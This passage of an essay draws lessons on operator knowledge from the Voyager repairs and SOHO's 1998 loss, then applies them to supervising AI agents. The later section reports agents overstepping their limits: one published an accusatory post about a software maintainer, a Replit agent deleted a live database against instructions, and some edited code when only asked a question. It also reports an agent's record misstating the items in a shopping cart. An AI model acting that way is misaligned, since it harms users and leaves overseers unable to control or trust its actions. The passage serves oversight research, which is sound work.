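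They sent the commands in early March 2024 and at first saw no improvement. Then specialists examining the raw radio signal noticed the value 333B repeating. It came from the computer's backup memory, which the mission had abandoned in 1981. Engineers had last filled that memory with the value 3333, but one bit in each location was stuck, so every location read 333B. The computer was sending back its whole memory without the markers that usually identify such data. The team recognised the memory readout because someone had recorded the defect four decades earlier.

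The engineers compared this readout with a "golden copy" of the memory that the team had saved before the failure. They found damage in 256 words, the contents of one chip. According to NASA (2024), this was about 3% of the total memory, and a particle from space may have hit the chip, or the chip may have worn out after 46 years.

The team could not repair the chip, and no other part of the memory had enough free space for all the chip's code. Two software engineers, Dave Cummings and Armen Arslanian, came from other JPL projects to split the code into pieces, fit them into unused parts of the memory, and correct every reference to the old locations. They worked from hand-drawn circuit diagrams and a poor scan of the printed source code, in which a B could look like an 8. Both are valid digits in the notation used for values such as 333B, so a misreading could easily have gone unnoticed.

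Cummings and Arslanian had no simulator, hardware copy or debugging software. They checked the code by reading it repeatedly and followed a checklist that grew to many pages. "We were never 100 per cent," Arslanian told Roeder. To reduce the risk, the team moved the code in stages, sending the part that packages engineering data first, on 18 April. On 20 April the spacecraft's reply showed that the change had worked, and the team could check its health for the first time in five months. The success was also good evidence that the method was sound before the engineers used it on the code for science data. Scientific American reports that all the remaining science instruments were returning data again after more than six months of work.

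### Reviving the roll thrusters in 2025

Voyager 1's thruster repair began with an old diagnosis that nobody had recently questioned. The spacecraft uses thrusters to control its roll, the rotation that keeps its star tracker on a guide star. In 2004 two heaters in the primary roll thrusters lost power, and the engineers concluded that they probably could not fix the heaters and switched to the backup thrusters. JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) quotes the mission manager, Kareem Badaruddin, as saying that the team accepted this because the backups worked well and few people expected the mission to last another 20 years.

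By 2025, residue was clogging the fuel tubes of the backup thrusters, which might have failed as early as that autumn. When the engineers reexamined the 2004 failure, one of them suggested that a disturbance in the heaters' power circuits might instead have moved a switch to the wrong position, in which case the team could move it back. JPL doesn't say which documents led to this idea. The 2004 team's reasonable guess had gradually become accepted as fact, which is not quite the same as losing knowledge of the thrusters.

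To test the idea, the team had to turn on the old thrusters before it knew whether their heaters would work. If the star tracker drifted too far from the guide star, the onboard software would fire the thrusters automatically, and firing them cold could cause a small explosion. The engineers therefore pointed the tracker as accurately as they could before the test, a precaution they knew to take only because they still understood this rule in software from the 1970s.

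The team also had a deadline, because the only antenna powerful enough to send commands to the Voyagers was due to close for upgrades from 4 May 2025 until February 2026, apart from short periods in August and December. If the thrusters had exploded, the team would not have known for almost a day. On 20 March, they saw the heater temperatures rise within 20 minutes of the first results.

### How SOHO's operators lost contact

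Unlike Voyager's engineers, who knew that their knowledge was incomplete and proceeded slowly, SOHO's operators did not know what they were missing. A joint investigation board (NASA/ESA, 1998) found that nothing on the spacecraft had broken before the accident, which was caused by errors in stored commands and a wrong decision by people on the ground.

SOHO had three gyroscopes that measured how fast the spacecraft was rolling. Its safe mode depended on gyro A, and gyro B detected excessive roll. To make gyro A last longer, the operators normally stopped it from spinning when they did not need it. This was safe as long as they enabled a software function that would restart it whenever safe mode began.

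In February 1997 a member of the operations team added an option to the command procedure A_CONFIG_N. The option stopped gyro A but did not enable the restart function. The board blamed the omission on that person's lack of system knowledge. An engineer from Matra Marconi Space, which built SOHO, had explained the restart rule by email when the team changed two related procedures. But nobody told the company, NASA or ESA about the change to A_CONFIG_N. The procedure's name stayed the same, so a list of procedure names would not have shown the change.

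The team first used the option on 24 June 1998, during a compressed maintenance schedule. That night (US Eastern time), one false belief about gyro A led to others.

| Time | On the spacecraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 7:16 p.m. | Gyro B, left on the wrong setting, reports 20 times the true roll rate and triggers safe mode. Gyro A is not spinning. | The team corrects gyro B's setting but does not check gyro A. |
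| 10:35 p.m. | The thrusters have started a real roll. Gyro B detects it and triggers safe mode again. | The team sees a roll on gyro B and none on gyro A, and decides that gyro B is faulty. |
| 11:53 p.m. | Gyro B switches off on command. | The team continues with the recovery. |
| 12:38 a.m. | The growing roll has turned SOHO away from the Sun, and safe mode begins for a third time. | The team still relies on gyro A. |
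| 12:43 a.m. | SOHO is out of control. | The team loses telemetry. |

A correction in the software caused the thrusters to start the roll. Each gyro reports a small rotation even when the spacecraft is still, and the software subtracts this known error. Gyro A had stopped and no longer produced the error, so the correction made the spacecraft appear to be rolling slowly. The software fired the thrusters to cancel this apparent roll, which made the spacecraft actually roll. Gyro A still reported zero, so the software could not detect the real roll.

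The operators could have prevented the loss at any time in those five hours by checking whether gyro A was spinning. The written script called for this check and for a look at three sets of telemetry that SOHO had stored just before it entered safe mode, but they did neither. After the first safe mode, they had moved back to the older of their two control rooms, which could not display the stored data conveniently, a problem someone had reported in 1994. The newer room could.

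Staff changes had left the team with less understanding of the spacecraft. The original members had received extensive training, but their replacements had fewer opportunities to train, and the board heard that nobody had time to watch the recorded sessions. Those who could read the commands did not fully understand the gyros. The team depended on two experts from ESA and Matra Marconi Space, who understood the gyros but did not know the programming language used for the procedures and so could not readily check the commands.

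The operators were also unaware that three of the four devices that delivered battery power had been disconnected for months. The board found no evidence that this caused the loss of control, but the disconnections may have shortened the time for which SOHO could transmit afterwards.

*SOHO’s Recovery* reports that ESA and the builder assembled an investigation team within hours. By December 1998, according to ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998), the observatory was collecting good data with all its instruments on, although it no longer had a spare roll gyro.

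### Which remedies have evidence behind them

With a simulator, operators can discover that they are wrong about how the onboard software behaves without risking the spacecraft. The best evidence for keeping one comes from New Horizons, where a second simulator sped up the recovery before the Pluto flyby. The person who wrote the recovery procedure was also still on the team more than nine years after launch, which makes New Horizons a useful contrast with SOHO.

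To be useful, a simulator has to match the spacecraft, and operators have to be willing to stop when it shows a problem. SOHO also had a simulator, but its operators had not updated it with every change to the onboard software. NASA's simulation had shown problems in the June schedule, but the team began the work while experts were still trying to find out why ESA's simulation gave different results.

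Simulators also age. Voyager's hardware copy failed partly because it was old. The simulator for the command computer remained usable because programmers rewrote it for modern machines, which Matsumoto says took considerable effort. This experience favours software simulators because a mission can move them to new computers, although they may miss faults that only real hardware would reveal.

The Voyager repairs provide stronger support for saving code and records. Engineers used the golden copy to identify the damaged chip and learn what the chip had contained. The copy also included decades of patches that an original manual would have left out. NEAR's investigators had no such copy for one of the spacecraft's computers. Making a copy regularly costs little compared with maintaining a laboratory full of old hardware.

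A copy of the code shows what the software does, but not why its designers wanted it to. The builder's email to SOHO's operators gave such a reason but did not prevent the mistake. A warning in the procedures might have worked better, because whoever edited A_CONFIG_N would have been more likely to see it. The board instead recommended formally controlling every change to the scripts for non-routine operations and retesting the whole script each time. That would also have protected operators who had never heard of the restart rule.

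The contribution of retired engineers is harder to assess. NASA says they have helped solve major problems on Voyager and passed their knowledge to younger colleagues. But no published account separates what they remembered from what others found in the archives, and the two engineers who rewrote the flight data code came from current projects. Retirees are probably most useful for finding the right document and explaining it. A mission can't rely on them for long, since those who worked on Voyager before its launch did so almost 50 years ago.

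The main argument for rehearsals is what has happened without them. SOHO's team had never used the new option in A_CONFIG_N before June 1998. A rehearsal that included an entry into safe mode could have shown that gyro A did not restart, if the simulator reproduced the restart function. Real emergencies are poorer practice. In March 1998 the same team had hurried a recovery from safe mode and triggered another entry into safe mode. The spacecraft suffered no lasting harm, which the board thought had given the operators false confidence. In June they again began the recovery almost at once, although SOHO could have stayed in a correctly working safe mode for at least 48 hours.

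Simpler onboard rules should be easier to pass on, and Voyager's team tried to create them before the staff shrank. Around 1990 it deleted software for cameras and flybys, prepared a basic sequence that repeats every year, and changed fault protection so that the probes would need less help from Earth. These steps may well have helped, but nobody has compared Voyager with a similar mission that did not take them. Simple software also may not stay simple. Matsumoto describes the command computer's code as "extremely unstructured" after many programmers had used tricks to fit new patches into its tiny memory. SOHO's safe mode was deliberately basic and independent of the main control computer until the effort to preserve gyro A made it also depend on a software setting.

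### Whether autonomy makes the loss worse

Operators get less practice when software handles more of the work. During the flybys, Voyager's team sent a new sequence every few days to a week. Now the basic yearly sequence restarts itself, and the team adds a set of extra activities about once every three months. Software also compares telemetry from the command computer with simulated predictions and alerts the operators to differences. This saves a small team a great deal of work, but engineers who don't make the comparisons themselves lose a chance to discover that their mental model is wrong.

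These changes plausibly contributed to the loss of knowledge on Voyager, but the evidence cannot show how much. The mission cut its staff over the same years, so the remaining engineers would have known less about some systems even if they had still commanded the probes every day. SOHO's operators had recovered the spacecraft from safe mode four times before that night and still misunderstood what safe mode required.

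However, old fault protection has kept working after many of its designers left. When a precise oscillator in Voyager 1's radio system failed in 1991, fault protection switched to the backup with no lasting effect on the mission. It also switched some thrusters on the two Voyager probes to their backups. Nobody on the ground had to remember the relevant rule for these switches to happen.

This record shows that onboard software can protect a spacecraft whose operators have forgotten some of its details, but not that they can safely forget them all. Voyager's engineers revised the fault protection for the long mission, so it has not run untouched since 1977. Fault protection also did not restore readable data in 2022 or 2023, and people had to reconstruct how the systems worked. SOHO's designers had provided the right protection too, but operators who did not understand it removed the automatic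 restart and then switched off the gyro that was detecting the roll.

Autonomy therefore seems to make operators need detailed knowledge of the software less often, but to make lacking it more harmful when they change the software or recover from an unfamiliar fault. The danger is greatest for functions that rarely run. Perseverance's operators see the results of its planner nearly every sol, so they can regularly correct their beliefs about it. They have far fewer chances to learn how its fault protection will respond to a failure that has never happened, especially after a patch that nobody has tested against that failure.

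## What carries over to the supervision of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or buying things online. Its users often give it a goal and look at the result later, much as spacecraft operators do. An argument that they will also have retrospective automation surprises rests on three premises:

1. Surprise is more likely under Woods and Sarter's three conditions: action without an immediate command, weak feedback and poor understanding.
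2. AI agents meet these conditions.
3. Agents work for long periods, and people often review the work only afterwards.

Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from software developers, who were early users of agents.

### Whether agents meet the conditions for surprise

None of the studies of AI agents described here tests the first premise directly by asking supervisors to predict an agent's next action. The nearest evidence concerns simpler algorithms. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), participants whose mental model fully matched an algorithm's objective predicted its behaviour with 97.5% accuracy. For all but one of the algorithms, however, most participants had formed a different model. People can apparently apply a correct rule once they have it, which supports teaching operators a planner's rules, but users of a language model have no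 such compact rule to learn.

Agents are designed to act without an immediate command, although many ask permission before certain actions. These requests would prevent surprises if people read them closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Reading the code can't replace reading the requests, because a command may delete data without leaving a trace in the code. The answers are self-reports from volunteers and a paid panel, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

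The second condition, weak feedback, takes a different form with agents. Spacecraft operators often have too little data, while an agent's user may have pages of it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology firm use an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's record of its steps was long and repetitive, and people missed small errors that mattered. One participant believed the record's statement that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two.

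Users also lack a good understanding of how agents work. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a participant who had asked for slides was surprised when the agent wrote them in HTML, the language of web pages. Users couldn't easily oversee work done with tools they didn't know. Even experts may lose understanding over time. In *Hedwig*'s (2026) survey of 21 experienced users, 12 worried that they would understand their own code less well.

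Most runs, however, do not go badly wrong. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a language model gave 87.5% of real coding sessions a success rating of 50 or more. The rating is a rough measure, since a session can succeed overall and still contain a surprise.

### How long agents work and when people check

Anthropic found that few runs of its coding agent, Claude Code, were long. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 45 minutes in January 2026, up from 25 minutes the previous autumn. Anthropic also says that some multi-agent systems run for hours. The turn measurements cover only Claude Code and end in early 2026, so long runs may well be more common now. A short run can also cause a retrospective surprise, since an agent can delete a file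 in an instant.

Developers supervise agents before, during and after a task. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one company. The developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the output and stepped in when necessary.

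Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent. We can't tell from the data whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

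The third premise therefore holds for some work, partly because users choose it. Unlike a rover team, a developer can watch the work live, but she then loses much of the time she hoped to save. Watching is also tiring. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### Defects that surprise nobody

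Someone who reviews an agent's work may also miss the problem altogether. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 36 people, who each did six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in another two it visibly failed a check. In the remaining two, the code passed the check but had a silent defect, such as mishandling an unusual case. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

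Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there were results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. The results show that a person can review faulty work and feel sure of it without ever being surprised, but not how often real agents make such mistakes, because the researchers planted the defects.

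In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure from Reddit posts and asked 73 experienced users about them. The users thought that more severe failures would be harder to notice. This is their opinion, but it fits the case of the planner that hides a weakening battery by working around it.

The argument's conclusion is reasonable, but none of these studies counted retrospective surprises. There is better evidence that supervisors will overlook some of what an agent did.

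### Where the comparison with spacecraft breaks down

Engineers can find out why a planner made a choice by rerunning its code, as they do with Perseverance's Crosscheck tool. An AI agent can offer an explanation in words, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite warnings in earlier research that such explanations may not reflect the process behind the output. Rerunning the agent may not show why it made the choice either, because a language model can respond differently to the same request.

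Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change what an agent does. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, used 500 scenarios to test whether agents do more than a harmless request calls for. They found that when the prompt spelled out what the agent was authorised to do, the agent matched its actions to that text instead of inferring the limits. An investigator could run a task many times with and without one sentence of the prompt and compare the results. This would provide evidence of a cause without relying on the agent's explanation, but it would show a difference in probabilities, not a definite reason for one past action.

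The people also differ in their training. Perseverance's staff attended flight school and rehearsed with a test rover, while anyone can start using an agent without any preparation. Experience with agents may not make up for this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, it had no significant link to success with silent defects, but skill in the programming language did. Beginners dealt with 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers with 39% and advanced programmers with 57%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

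People who supervise AI agents have an advantage over spacecraft operators because they can often undo what an agent did. A developer, for example, can usually restore an earlier version of a file. A rover that misses a passing dust devil cannot observe it again. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, though its own model classified them.

Perseverance's planner chooses among activities that people wrote, so an unexpected schedule is usually legitimate. The most important difference with AI agents is that they can take actions that nobody listed or permitted. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a change to a software project. After the project rejected the change because AI had generated it, the agent looked up information about the project's maintainer and published a post accusing him of discrimination.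 The user's request had not covered any action against him. In another case, an agent made by the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it not to change anything.

Less dramatic breaches follow the same pattern. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, reports that some agents treat a question about code as permission to change it. A developer who finds the changes later might think they are sensible but still object, because she had only asked a question.

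An unexpected action is therefore stronger evidence of a fault in an agent than in a planner. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses surprise as evidence of this kind, grading agents partly on whether a reasonable user would be surprised or annoyed by what they did. It treats crossing a stated limit as worse than crossing an unstated one. It scores the consequences separately, so an unauthorised action can count as a breach even if it did little harm. A reviewer needs both judgements, because a good result doesn't show that the agent was allowed to produce it.

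### A language model plans two drives on Mars

Perseverance's drives of 8 and 10 December 2025 fall between these two kinds of supervision, because a language model proposed the route but people examined it before the rover moved. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human planners normally mark out a route with waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. For these drives, the team gave the job to Claude, Anthropic's language model, which can also interpret images. Claude analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

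The engineers then ran the drive commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

JPL's account does not mention any edits to the route, but Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* says the engineers needed to make only minor changes. In one narrow corridor, ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly than the orbital images did, so the drivers divided the route more precisely. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, also credits this detail to Anthropic, which has an interest in presenting its model's work favourably.

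The ripples show the value of evidence that doesn't come from the model. The drivers could compare the route with pictures of the ground, whereas the participant with the shopping cart relied on the agent's own record. Simulation gave the engineers another check, but it can only test a route against the terrain and rover behaviour it represents.

Neither account measures what the reviewers understood. JPL doesn't say whether they could explain why the model preferred one path to another, or predict where it would place waypoints on different terrain. It doesn't report how long the review took or whether the reviewers would have caught a planted error. These questions can't be answered from two completed drives, because a good route would have succeeded even if nobody had checked it carefully. The rover can also steer around obstacles between waypoints, which may have made up for small flaws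 in the plan.

JPL could test how well its drivers review AI-planned routes by planting dangerous waypoints in some of them and counting how many the drivers find. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect the AI to halve planning time. If its use became routine, this test would matter more, because drivers who planned fewer routes themselves would get less practice at recognising bad ones.

### Which spacecraft practices transfer

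**Predicting a range of outcomes** transfers only in part. A user can try a task in a test environment before giving the agent access to anything important, and *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes such test runs to reveal constraints that the user forgot to mention. But rare actions are easy to miss. If an agent does something harmful in one run out of 100, a user who does ten test runs has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.99¹⁰). The user would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and only if the test resembled the real task.

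Limits that hold in every run are more useful for supervising both agents and planners. A developer who denies an agent access to a live database doesn't have to predict what the agent would do there. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 53% of developers said they restricted their agents' access.

**Records made for reconstructing events** carry over best, because they don't require anyone to understand how the model works. Yet only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions. The record should come from the tools and files the agent used, not just from its summary. For example, Qu and colleagues' test intercepts the agent's commands and collects the event record that each product makes, so that the two can be compared.

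A complete record can still be too long to read. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether AI monitors could find the important decisions in long coding projects and point to the evidence. The monitors did better in most settings when the material was organised by related behaviour, for instance when records of an agent's work grouped each request with the actions and responses that followed. The benchmark does not measure whether people make better judgements after reading the monitors' findings.

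A clearer display can give people false confidence. In another experiment with 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added a list of the task's requirements, marked as met or not, with links to the evidence. Participants judged 77% of results correctly with the list and 73% with the ordinary display, not a meaningful difference in a study of this size. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list, compared with 3.6 without it. The marks followed the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the list repeated the mistake.

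Training on odd cases probably helps, but the effect may fade quickly. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. The table shows how they did on the silent defects, first by round and then by what came before.

| When the silent defect appeared | Defects resolved |
|---|---|
| First round | 10 of 36 (28%) |
| Second round | 18 of 35 (51%) |
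| Immediately after a visible failure | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| After a visible failure and then a correct task | 1 of 11 (9%) |

The improvement between rounds may come from the feedback, practice or both. The last row covers only six people, but it suggests that a single success can make a reviewer relax. Planting occasional defects in ordinary work might therefore be better than giving one course at the start.

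Hearing about failures does not replace practice. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that knowing about problems made developers less careful, but it wasn't enough to make most of them review every type of action closely.

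**A specialist interpreter** like JPL's proposed autonomy engineer is harder to transfer to AI agents. Someone who knows a planner's rules can work out why it dropped a panorama, but expertise does not give anyone the same access to a language model's reasons. A specialist could still collect past surprises, run repeated tests and check whether an agent had permission for what it did. An organisation that runs many agents could afford such a person, but a developer working alone could not. The experiment with silent defects also suggests that the specialist should know the work the agent is doing, since programming skill helped people and familiarity with agents did not.
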